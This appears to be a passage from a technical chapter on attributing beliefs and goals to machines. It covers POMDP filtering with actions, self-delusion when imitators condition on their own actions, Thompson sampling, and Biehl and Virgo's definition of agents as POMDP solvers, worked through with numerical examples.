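κ(h′, s | h, a) = ν(h′ | h, a) · φ(s | h′, a)

The factor ν gives the probability of the next hidden state, and φ gives the probability of the sensor value once the hidden state has changed. Suppose the robot has a third action, "look", which turns the draft sensor towards the gap at the edge of the door. Looking does not move the door, so ν is the same as for waiting. But the robot now feels a draft with probability 0.98 if the door is open and 0.02 if it is shut, so φ is different. From a starting belief of 0.5, the three actions give these beliefs that the door is open:

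| Action | Before the reading | After a draft | After no draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.111 |
| Push | 0.9 | 0.976 | 0.529 |
| Look | 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.020 |

When the robot senses a draft, it ends up with almost the same belief whether it pushed or looked, but for different reasons. Pushing probably opened the door, while looking gave the robot better evidence without moving the door. Without a draft, a robot that looked can be nearly certain that the door is shut, while one that pushed has little idea whether it is open or shut.

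The two actions also differ in the average belief after the reading. For a push, a draft has probability 0.83, so the average is 0.83 × 0.976 + 0.17 × 0.529 = 0.9. For a look, both readings are equally likely, and the average is 0.5, the same as before the action. Under the attributed model, then, a robot can expect a look to make it more certain whether the door is open, but not to make it more confident on average that the door is open.

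The action has to appear in κ even if it affects only sensing. A state that stands for waiting and one that stands for looking may both carry a belief of 0.5, but after a draft the belief becomes 0.818 for waiting and 0.980 for looking. The action-free model therefore fails here, as it did for pushing and waiting.

Whether an action changes the hidden state also depends on what the observer includes in that state. If h includes the sensor's direction as well as the door's position, looking changes h. Sometimes the sensor value depends on the previous hidden state as well as the new one. Kaelbling and colleagues note that enlarging the set of hidden states can convert such a model into the standard form.

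Most real actions both change the hidden state and provide information about it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and that one that drives into a dead end learns where it is from the crash. The POMDP framework therefore has no separate category for information-gathering actions. The tiger problem includes the two extremes. Listening provides information without changing anything, whereas opening a door moves the tiger and produces a sound that carries no information about where it went.

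Psychologists draw a related distinction based on an action's purpose. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied players of Tetris, a video game about fitting falling pieces together. They found that players sometimes move or rotate a piece to make the problem easier to think about, rather than to carry out a plan. These actions have a cognitive purpose, but unlike the robot's look, they affect ν because they change the game.

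The same physical action can also serve either purpose. In *Learning or doing?*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) give the example of pressing on a door either to open it or to find out whether it is locked. Four experiments in *Learning looks different from doing* show that untrained observers infer which kind of purpose a person has from their movements. The functions ψ, α and κ specify how a press would affect the door and the sensor, but not the purpose of the press, so an observer who wants to explain why the robot pressed also has to attribute a goal to it.

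### Actions that exist only in the interpretation

The action function need not describe the machine's output. Biehl and Virgo define influenced filtering for machines that have no outputs. If the machine does have outputs, the observer may use them as the actions but doesn't have to. For example, the observer could count pushes with the left arm and pushes with the right arm as the same action. Biehl and Virgo require the actions to match the outputs only when they go on to attribute goals.

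An attributed action may have no effect on the world. If we strip the five-state machine for the tiger problem down to its memory, we are left with a counter that goes up on "left", goes down on "right", and returns to zero on the next input after reaching 2 or −2. The counter cannot open anything, but an observer can still interpret the states 2 and −2 as opening a door and the other three as listening, and every update is then consistent with the tiger model. The "opening" is real only in that it explains why the attributed belief jumps from 0.97 back to 0.5.

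The machine's transitions still limit which actions the observer can attribute. In the tiger model, opening a door must return the belief to 0.5, so the same interpretation would be inconsistent if the counter went on to 3 after another "left". The actual environment imposes no such limit. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with much of the literature on the free energy principle, which derives the attributed model from the actual environment, so that the two cannot differ.

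The drawback is that the attributed beliefs can be persistently wrong. Suppose the counter receives sounds from a real tiger that stays behind the left door, and each sound is correct with probability 0.85. The count reaches 2 before −2 in about 97% of rounds. Under the attributed model, each "opening" puts the tiger behind a random door, so about half the rounds should end on each side. Someone who kept a record would soon notice that the doors were not opening. The counter keeps nothing from earlier rounds, so the attributed belief starts each round at 0.5.

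## Why is one's own action not evidence about the hidden state?

A passenger who sees the driver brake hard can infer that something is in the road, but the driver learns nothing about the road from braking. In the influenced filtering equation, an action changes what the system should expect next but never counts as evidence about the present hidden state. This is right for an agent's own actions but would be wrong for someone observing them. The difference matters most for machines that learn to act by predicting what somebody else would do, because they learn to infer hidden facts from another agent's actions and may then wrongly draw the same inferences from their own.

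### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. The hidden state h is the number of the box with the prize, the action a is the number of the box that somebody opens, and the sensor value s is what they find. An expert who knows h always opens the right box. A model fitted to records of the expert's play contains these probabilities:

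P(h) = 1/2 for each box

P(a | h) = 1 if a = h, and 0 otherwise

P(s = prize | h, a) = 1 if a = h, and 0 otherwise

This model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives P(h = 1 | a = 1) = 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, and the prize is always there.

Now the model has to play by itself, without access to h. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the expert's choice, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on a = 1 as before, it again assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2 instead. But the box it picks will hold a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

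The error comes from P(a | h), which describes somebody who knew h before choosing. This time nobody did. The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, do(a), which sets the action from outside the modelled process. After the box is open, the two ways of calculating the belief are

conditioning: P(h | a, s) = η · P(h) · P(a | h) · P(s | h, a)

intervening: P(h | do(a), s) = η · P(h) · P(s | h, a)

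where η rescales the probabilities as before. The second line has no P(a | h). An intervention has the same probability whatever h is, so its term multiplies every hypothesis equally and cancels. Before the box is open, do(a) therefore leaves the belief at 1/2, and the probability of a prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

If the model opens box 1, its belief that the prize is there should go as follows:

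| Treatment of the choice | Before looking | After a prize | After a frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Intervening | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

A model that conditions on its own action of opening box 1 assigns probability zero to finding a frog there. The action rules out the prize being in box 2, because the expert would not then have opened box 1, and the frog rules out the prize being in box 1. If the model instead treats the action as an intervention, the frog implies that the prize is in box 2.

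Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the general rule with a lawn sprinkler that people run for longer in some seasons than in others. A farmer who sees that it has run for ten minutes can infer something about the season, and so about the rain, but a farmer who sets it to run for ten minutes learns nothing about either from doing so. To calculate the effect of setting it, the farmer writes the joint probability as a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes, and deletes the sprinkler's factor. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) builds the distinction into its definition of an action, which pairs the variables that an agent sets with the variables that it then observes.

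*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) gives the example of a statistician who fits a model to some data and uses it to simulate more. She would never count the simulated data as evidence, since they only reflect what her model already contains. But if the source of the original data receives her simulation and sends back a response that depends on it, she needs the simulation to interpret the response. Her posterior should then include the probability of the response given the simulation, but not the probability of the simulation itself.

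### Why the filter with an action function avoids the error

The influenced filter has no P(a | h) to delete, because the attributed model κ(h′, s | h, a) takes the action as given and assigns it no probability. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers have always worked this way. They treat an action as selecting the probability distribution, so when they "condition" on an action they get the second formula without having to think about interventions.

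We can also show that nothing is lost by leaving the term out. In an influenced interpretation the action is α(m), so once we know the internal state m,

P(a | h, m) = 1 if a = α(m), and 0 otherwise

for every h. Bayes' rule then gives

P(h | m, a) = P(a | h, m) · ψ(h | m) / P(a | m) = ψ(h | m)

for the action that the system takes. The action depends on the hidden state only through m, and ψ(h | m) already contains everything that m implies about h under the interpretation. The result also holds for a system that chooses at random, as long as the probabilities depend only on m, because P(a | h, m) is then still the same for every h. Conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

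The expert with the boxes also satisfies this condition. The expert's internal state records where the prize is, so given that state, opening box 1 gives no further evidence about the prize's location. The imitator goes wrong by combining the expert's P(a | h) with a memory that contains no record of h.

### What an observer can learn from the same push

Suppose the robot pushes whenever its latest camera reading is "closed". As before, a "closed" reading raises its belief that the door is closed from 1/2 to 2/3, and it pushes.

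An observer across the room can see the robot but not the door or the camera's output. The observer also starts from even odds and knows how the robot works. Because the robot pushes exactly when the camera returns "closed", the observer can infer the reading from the push, so P(closed | push) is also 2/3. This is the probability that the door was closed when the robot decided to push. The robot has already used the reading to reach its own belief of 2/3. If it also updated on its push, it would count the same reading twice. Its odds would go from 2:1 to 4:1, and its belief from 2/3 to 0.8, with no new information about the door.

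An observer who could read the robot's memory would learn nothing about the door from the push. An observer who could see that the door was open would learn only that the camera had made a mistake. What an observer learns from an action therefore depends on what the agent knew and the observer did not. Inverse planning, which infers beliefs and goals from recorded behaviour, relies on the term that the agent has to leave out. An observer who attributes beliefs to a machine must calculate those beliefs separately from their own, because the same push can change what the observer believes about the door without changing the belief they attribute to the robot.

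### Repeated choices and Thompson sampling

A self-delusion can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-armed bandit, a gambling machine with five levers. One arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The hidden state is which arm is best. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

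Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The missing reward should divide arm 3's odds relative to any other arm by three, since 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. If the imitator also conditions on its own pull, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in an arm each time it pulls that arm and gets nothing.

In one of the published runs, an imitator that conditioned on its actions pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. By the end it should have favored arm 3 over the best arm, arm 1, by about 31 billion to one, because it counted its own pulls as evidence. Based on the rewards alone, the odds would have been almost 20,000 to one in favor of arm 1. Of three such runs, one settled on the best arm and two mostly got stuck on a wrong one. In three runs where the imitators treated their actions as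 interventions, they explored more widely at first and pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15 in the last five rounds. Six short runs can only illustrate the effect.

The correct imitator chooses its next action from

P(next a | do(past a), past s) = Σₕ P(next a | h) · P(h | do(past a), past s)

A simple way to do this is to draw one value of h at random from the current belief and act as the expert would if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for balancing exploration against reward. Ortega and Braun (2013) argue in *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* that it is therefore a principled method and more than a useful heuristic.

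Its justification has limits. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) prove that such an agent converges on the right expert's behaviour if no early mistake permanently cuts off the evidence (roughly, a condition related to ergodicity) and if any two hypotheses the agent can't tell apart call for the same policy. They also allow that the rule may be seen as an approximation to the decision problem's optimal solution, in which the agent plans its information-gathering in advance instead of drawing a hypothesis at random.

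*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) links these delusions to a familiar failure of self-driving cars. An imitator trained on images that include the dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake indicator is lit. For the human driver, a hazard in the road caused both the braking and the light. When the imitator brakes, the light comes on whether or not there is a hazard, and the imitator then treats the light as a reason to keep braking.

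### When conditioning is harmless

Conditioning on its own actions does an imitator no harm if it can see the state. For example, an imitator that can see where the prize is makes the same prediction from a as from do(a). Conditioning is also harmless if the expert knew nothing relevant that the imitator doesn't know, because the expert's action then gives no information about the state beyond what their shared history already gives.

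Even if the imitator can't see the hidden state, informative sensor values can limit the error from treating its own action as evidence. Suppose the best arm of the bandit paid with probability 0.99 and the others with probability 0.01. An imitator that conditioned on its pull would multiply the odds for that arm by 6, but if the pull paid nothing, it would also multiply them by 1/99, for a combined factor of about 0.06. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect may be negligible in many practical domains for this reason.

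When one's own action is not evidence about the hidden state, more recordings of the expert do not help. The model of the boxes already predicted perfectly, but it lacked the causal structure, which recordings may not reveal. Suppose that a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look exactly the same as the expert's, with each box chosen half the time and the prize always in the chosen box. But in this case do(a = 1) does put the prize in box 1, so predicting a prize with certainty is correct.

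How much of the structure one needs to know depends on the environment. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a "do-wrapper" that corrects a predictive model from outside. The model predicts the next observation with no action, the wrapper overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model continues predicting from there. The designer only has to know which variables each action sets. This treats actions exactly right in the paper's environments, where an action affects everything else through those variables. It can't correct the model's errors about how the environment changes.

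Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call counterfactual teaching. The model acts, and at each step an expert who knows the hidden state h reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the model for predicting the expert's action poorly, but the model's own action takes effect and enters the history. The model therefore learns that the actions in its history carry no information about h. This method requires the expert to be present during training. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, no recording shows what would have followed with the same hidden state. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

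### Training a model on its own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that the model can do without the expert if it can try its own actions and see the real results. In the expert's data, the probability of an outcome s after an action a is

P(s | a) = Σₕ P(s | h, a) · P(h) · P(a | h) / P(a)

In data from the model's own play, a and h are independent, so P(a | h) = P(a) and the formula becomes

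P(s | a) = Σₕ P(s | h, a) · P(h)

The correct probability is P(s | do(a)), which treats the agent's action as an intervention rather than as evidence. A model retrained on its own play can keep conditioning on its actions as before and get the right answer. In the boxes example, it would see a frog after half of its choices and learn to predict one half. The model never has to see the hidden state h, but h must vary independently of the model's choices.

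Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock of 15 switches. The first ten bits of the code were always the same and the last five changed from game to game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so they never had to try a switch twice. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would open once the last switches had been flipped. This inference is sound when an expert flips the switches, because the expert knows the code, but not when the model flips them without knowing it. In a simplified version with three unknown bits, flipping the three switches in turn tries only four of the eight possible combinations, yet the model gave a probability close to 1 that the lock would open.

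The delusion, measured as the divergence between the model's predictions that the lock would open and the correct probabilities, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773 after retraining on the model's own games. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining improved its predictions far more than its play. A model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games, which suggests that the expert's games were still useful. The experiment supports the mathematics in a toy setting, with a hidden state that the designers had built in.

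A model may also be wrong about what kind of player it is. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, choosing a heart first wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A model trained on such players and asked to produce a winning game therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds from then on and always win. The model's first move is therefore bad evidence about its own later moves, even though the same move is good evidence about a random player's.

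Models with a similar problem played tic-tac-toe better after being retrained on their own games. When they played first and were asked to win, their average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 over two rounds. However, the measured mismatch between their predictions and their play did not fall steadily, and in theory it is guaranteed to vanish only in the limit.

Ortega and colleagues applied their argument to language models in 2021, when GPT-3 was the leading example. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu, but a language model that guesses the same sentence, and then reads it back as if a person had written it, will treat its guess as a fact. They warned that adding a model's output to its training text would only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues' later result is compatible with this warning, because their retraining data included the real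 outcome of each action, whereas a corpus of the model's own text doesn't show what was really on the menu.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found an effect of the predicted kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the models updated the total at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly with an error-free history but still got worse when it contained errors. The paper calls this effect "self-conditioning".

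Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation is that they were trained on their own actions, which Sinha and colleagues suggest may direct a model towards success and away from the most likely continuation. But these models also worked without their reasoning from earlier turns and did not refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show which difference mattered, or whether the ordinary models were drawing false inferences about a hidden state. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) restates both findings and notes that models can keep a counter that only goes up by one where they fail to keep a running total, so the difficulty of each step also matters.

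Training a model on its own predictions isn't sufficient in general. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), which deals with models that predict the results of actions, points out that this training improves the accuracy of a single sequence but does not target the difference between one action and another. Its method teaches the model the difference an action makes in situations the model itself has generated.

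### Agents that do not know what they did

So far we have assumed that an agent knows which action it took, even if it should not treat the action as evidence. In the brain, this knowledge could come from a signal that neuroscientists call an efference copy. When the motor system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then allow for the effects of the movement. Ortega and colleagues compare this to marking an action as an intervention, and mention the hypothesis that efference copies explain why people can't tickle themselves.

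An agent without such a signal has to treat its past action as one more hidden variable. Suppose the robot with the draft sensor starts from even odds, pushes or waits with equal probability, and keeps no record of which it did. If it then feels a draft, the probability that it pushed rises from 0.5 to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.55), or about 0.60. Its belief that the door is open should be about 0.913, compared with 0.976 if it knew it had pushed and 0.818 if it knew it had waited.

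*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares "action-aware" and "action-unaware" agents in simulation. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents update their beliefs and choose their actions by approximate Bayesian inference. Some versions follow theories of motor control that don't use efference copies. An action-aware agent remembers its past actions and evaluates only future ones. An action-unaware agent considers whole sequences of past and future actions and uses its observations to infer which sequence it has been following.

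The study trained ten agents of each kind to reach a goal in a small T-shaped maze. All the aware agents succeeded consistently from episode 33, apart from a few later lapses, and all the unaware agents from episode 36. On a three-by-three grid, the two kinds first reached a 100% success rate in episodes 37 and 38. Both then became less reliable, and the unaware agents' success rate had the larger drops. The unaware agents did well considering their handicap, but they could usually infer their action from their change of position, because they could tell exactly which square they were on and every move had a fixed result. A door that may or may not have opened, observed through a poor sensor, would be a harder test.

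A system may also learn to allow for its own effects without receiving a separate signal. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a small neural network had to predict its four input channels, one of which was altered by its own output. In a control group, noise with matching statistics altered that channel instead. After the researchers disconnected the outputs, the first group recovered 74.8% of its earlier accuracy and the control group 57.2%. The paper attributes the difference to the first group having learned which changes it caused, but does not consider the recovery decisive on its own.

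### A framework in which actions are evidence

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reject the rule that an agent must not learn from its own choices. Their agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. After each action, the agent multiplies the probability of every universe by the probability that it would have taken that action in that universe. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately keep this second factor, which is the term P(a | h) again. They describe the alternative with do(a), in which the agent updates only on what it perceives, but decide against it.

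The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats its choice as an intervention, so it holds its belief about the other copy fixed and defects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence, so it expects the other copy to choose as it does and cooperates. Philosophers have long disagreed about which theory is rational.

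This is consistent with the result about the influenced filter. If both copies are in the same state m, an observer who knows m and α can predict both actions, so they learn nothing by watching one. Meulemans and colleagues' agent is uncertain about its own policy, so it can learn something about itself from its choice, and therefore about anything that resembles it.

Such an agent can still delude itself about the boxes. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to universes in which its choices match the prize's location and 1/2 to universes in which the two are unrelated. Once it has picked a box, it expects a prize with probability 0.75, whereas an agent that treated the pick as an intervention would expect one with probability 0.5. The first time it finds a frog, it can rule out all the universes in which its choices match. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge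 on the truth if the actual universe is among those it considers. If it considers only universes in which it always picks the right box, it cannot correct its beliefs even after finding a frog.

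## When can a goal be attributed as well as beliefs?

An observer who has worked out what the robot believes about the door still can't explain why the robot pushes it. The influenced filtering equation describes how each push should change the robot's belief, and it holds even if pushing is the worst thing the robot could do. To attribute a goal to a machine, Biehl and Virgo also require each of its outputs to be the best action for some reward, given the belief that the observer attributes to the machine at that moment.

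### The definition

Take a Moore machine whose output in state m is ω(m). The observer attributes a POMDP to it, which consists of hidden states, a model κ(h′, s | h, a) and a reward r(h, a), with the machine's inputs as sensor values and its outputs as actions. The observer also chooses an interpretation map ψ. The machine can be interpreted as solving the POMDP if

1. ψ and κ form a consistent influenced filtering interpretation of the machine, with the output function ω as the action function α, and
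2. ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)) for every internal state m.

Here π\* is the optimal policy of the POMDP, written as a function of the belief. Biehl and Virgo propose calling a machine paired with such a POMDP an agent, so a machine with two such interpretations gives two agents.

To find π\*, we need the belief update and a way to compare actions by their long-run results. For a belief b, an action a and a sensor value s, the new belief is

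f(b, a, s)(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, s | h, a) · b(h) / P(s | b, a)

where P(s | b, a) is the numerator summed over h′, the probability of receiving s. The optimal value V\*(b) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from belief b. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V\*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₕ b(h) · r(h, a) + γ · Σₛ P(s | b, a) · V\*(f(b, a, s)) ]

The first sum is the agent's expected immediate reward. The second is the value of the agent's next belief, averaged over the sensor values it might receive. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes discounting as a softened time limit, with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.9 that is ten steps, as if the task had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each one. The policy π\*(b) picks the action that achieves the maximum.

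V\* appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a belief depends on the values of the beliefs that can follow it. The equation therefore already includes the value of gathering information. An action that gives no immediate reward may be optimal if the sensor value it produces leads to better choices later.

### Proposition 1

The Bellman equation assumes that future beliefs follow the update f. If the machine's attributed beliefs changed in some other way, π\* would be the right policy for a different system. Proposition 1 in Biehl and Virgo's paper rules this out. Suppose that a machine has a consistent interpretation as solving a POMDP, that it is in state m, and that it receives an input s to which the interpretation gives a positive probability. Then for every state m′ that can come next,

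ψ(h′ | m′) = f(ψ(m), π\*(ψ(m)), s)(h′) for every h′

The proof takes three steps. Condition 1 gives the influenced consistency equation, with ω(m) as the action. Since s has positive probability, we can divide by that probability, which leaves

ψ(h′ | m′) = f(ψ(m), ω(m), s)(h′)

Condition 2 then lets us replace ω(m) with π\*(ψ(m)), so V\*(ψ(m)) is an optimal value function on the machine's states, with ω as its optimal policy. These states can be counters or voltages instead of stored probabilities, as long as ψ translates them into beliefs that change correctly.

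Machines of this kind exist whenever there is an optimal policy π\*, because one can solve the POMDP and build a machine whose internal state is the belief itself, whose update is f and whose output is given by π\*.

### Sondik's two-state problem

Biehl and Virgo also construct a specific machine, from an example in Sondik's 1978 paper *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. It has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. They list these transition probabilities and rewards:

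| Action | Present hidden state | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −3 |

The sensor value depends on the action and on the new hidden state:

| Action | New hidden state | Sensor value 1 | Sensor value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
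| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The machine's internal state m is a number from 0 to 1, and ψ interprets it as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Its update rule is a set of formulas that mention neither probabilities nor hidden states:

| Present state | Next state after sensor value 1 | Next state after sensor value 2 |
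|---|---|---|
| m below 0.1188 | 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2 | 2 − 20/(15 − 3m) |
| m at least 0.1188 | 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60) | 12/(40 − 5m) − 1/5 |

We can check condition 1 by comparing these formulas with Bayes' rule. At m = 0.5 the machine takes action 2, and the probability that the next hidden state is 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. If the sensor value is 1, the weights are 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for state 1 and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 for state 2. The new belief is therefore 0.405/0.625 = 0.648, and the machine's formula gives the same value, 1.8 − 72/62.5 = 0.648. If the sensor value is 2, Bayes' rule gives 0.045/0.375 = 0.12, and the machine's formula gives 12/37.5 − 0.2 = 0.12.

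At m = 0.05 the machine takes action 1, and the prediction for state 1 is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.485. Sensor value 1 then gives 0.097/0.406, or about 0.239, and sensor value 2 gives 0.388/0.594, or about 0.653. The formulas in the first row give the same two numbers.

Condition 2 fails for the table as printed. When the machine is sure that the hidden state is 1, it takes action 2, which earns nothing, although action 1 would earn 4. The policy makes sense only if the entries are costs. Sondik's paper deals with discounted costs, and *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), a survey that covers Sondik's paper, writes the Bellman equation with a minimum where Biehl and Virgo have a maximum.

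Reversing the signs isn't quite enough to match the published switching point of 0.1188. With the probabilities in the tables above, the best point to switch is about 0.164. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* reprints the problem with a discount factor of 0.9, and for action 1 and state 1 it has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 where the tables have 0.2 and 0.8. With Hansen's probabilities, the best point is about 0.119.

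We can see this from the Bellman equation. Reverse the signs, so that action 1 earns −4 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, while action 2 earns 0 and 3. For γ = 0.9 and a belief b that the state is 1, the solution is the larger of two straight lines (with rounded coefficients):

action 1: 12.27b + 19.36(1 − b)

action 2: 15.39b + 18.75(1 − b)

The lines cross at b = 0.164. At b = 0.5, action 2 earns 1.5 immediately. It leads to the belief 0.648, worth 16.57, with probability 0.625, and to the belief 0.12, worth 18.51, with probability 0.375. The total is 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.625 × 16.57 + 0.375 × 18.51) = 17.07, which matches the second line. Action 1 would yield 15.83.

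At the belief 0.12, however, action 1 is worth 18.51 and action 2 only 18.35. The published machine takes action 2 because 0.12 is just above its switching point of 0.1188. This error does not affect the definition, and reversing the signs and moving the switching point, along with the update formulas that depend on it, would repair the example. But the error shows that an interpretation can pass every test of its beliefs and still fail as an attribution of a goal.

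### Rewards that the machine never receives

In most reinforcement learning, a program receives its reward as a number and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Here the reward appears only in the observer's interpretation, and Biehl and Virgo point out that the machine never observes it. In Sondik's problem, a machine that did observe its rewards would have to be a different machine. Each action has a different reward in each hidden state, so the reward would reveal after every step which state the machine had just been in, and its belief could not move from 0.5 to 0.648.

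An engineer may therefore find no stored goal inside such a machine. The evidence for the goal is the match between ω and π\*. The machine doesn't need to calculate the Bellman equation either. Sondik's machine compares m with a fixed number chosen by whoever did the planning.

The actions also only have to be optimal in the environment that the machine is taken to believe it is in. One example is the robot whose arm has lost its motor, with the earlier rewards of 1 for getting through the door and −100 for driving into it while it is shut. Either outcome ends the task, all other actions have a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The camera returns "closed" after every push, but each push and reading together still raise the attributed belief that the door is open, from 0.5 to 0.818, then 0.930, then 0.972. After seven pushes and seven "closed" readings, the belief is 0.9993, and driving is optimal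 under that belief.

The robot then hits the door. Under the definition, it is still an agent that wants to get through, because every update and action was correct according to the model attributed to it.

### Beliefs about the actions not taken

Consistent filtering doesn't constrain what the robot that always waits believes about pushing, but the Bellman equation does, because it compares the chosen action with all the others.

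Suppose an observer attributes to this robot a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the door open, a penalty of 0.5 for each push, and the belief that a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.9, a door that stays open is worth 10. If the door is equally likely to be open or shut, waiting forever is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while pushing once and then waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1. This attribution is wrong because it implies that the robot should push, but the robot waits.

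The observer can explain the robot's waiting by saying either that it believes pushing has no effect or that it wants the door shut. Waiting is optimal in either case. The definition therefore rules out some combinations of belief and goal, but it doesn't remove the circularity that McGregor and colleagues describe, in which a change in one can be offset by a change in the other.

An observer who knows an agent's goal in advance can use it to decide between competing beliefs. If the counting machine had an output, wanted only money and bought a ticket priced at 0.65, the Beta belief would fit. The two-coin belief would not, because under it the ticket is worth only 0.638. But if the goal is not known in advance, an observer who prefers the two-coin belief can add that the machine enjoys gambling, with a reward of 0.02 for each ticket. Buying is then optimal under that belief too.

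### Goals that explain nothing

If the reward is the same number c for every hidden state and action, the total discounted reward is c/(1 − γ) whatever the machine does. Every action is then optimal, provided that tied actions all count as optimal, so every output function satisfies condition 2. The observer can therefore add this empty goal to any consistent attribution of beliefs in which the machine's outputs are the actions. Since every machine has the trivial interpretation with one hidden state, every Moore machine, even one that always returns the same output, solves some POMDP.

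Requiring a single best action for each belief is not enough to exclude such cases, because any deterministic machine can meet this requirement. Let the hidden state be a copy n of the machine's own internal state, and attribute to the machine certainty about n. Let the reward be 1 if the action a equals ω(n), the action the machine takes in state n, and 0 otherwise. Let the actions have no effect on n or on the inputs. Then ω(n) is the only optimal action in each state n. The goal attributed to the machine is to do whatever it does, much like the lectern's attributed goal of staying where it is.

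So the definition can rule out a particular account of a machine's beliefs and goals, but it cannot separate agents from everything else. For example, it rules out the account in which the waiting robot wants the door open and believes that pushing would open it. To choose between the accounts that remain, an observer needs another standard, such as the simplicity that Orseau and colleagues measure.

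### What exactness excludes

Although any system can be attributed an empty goal, almost none can be attributed an interesting one, because the definition requires exact beliefs and exactly optimal actions. Sondik's machine needs a state for every number between 0 and 1. If a computer rounded m to two decimals, m would go from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of 0.648, and the interpretation would no longer be consistent. Biehl and Virgo say that approximate inference falls outside their definition, and that they accepted this to keep the concepts simple.

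Optimality is at least as demanding. *POMDP solution*, a text hosted by Bielefeld University, notes that finding an optimal policy for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For an infinite horizon, the corresponding existence problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case. A given machine may still solve some POMDP, since the observer can choose a simple one to fit it, but these results make it unlikely that a system in a complicated setting acts optimally for the goal that people would naturally ascribe to it. Under this definition, a go program that beats every human but occasionally misses the best move does not have the goal of winning at go as the game is really played.

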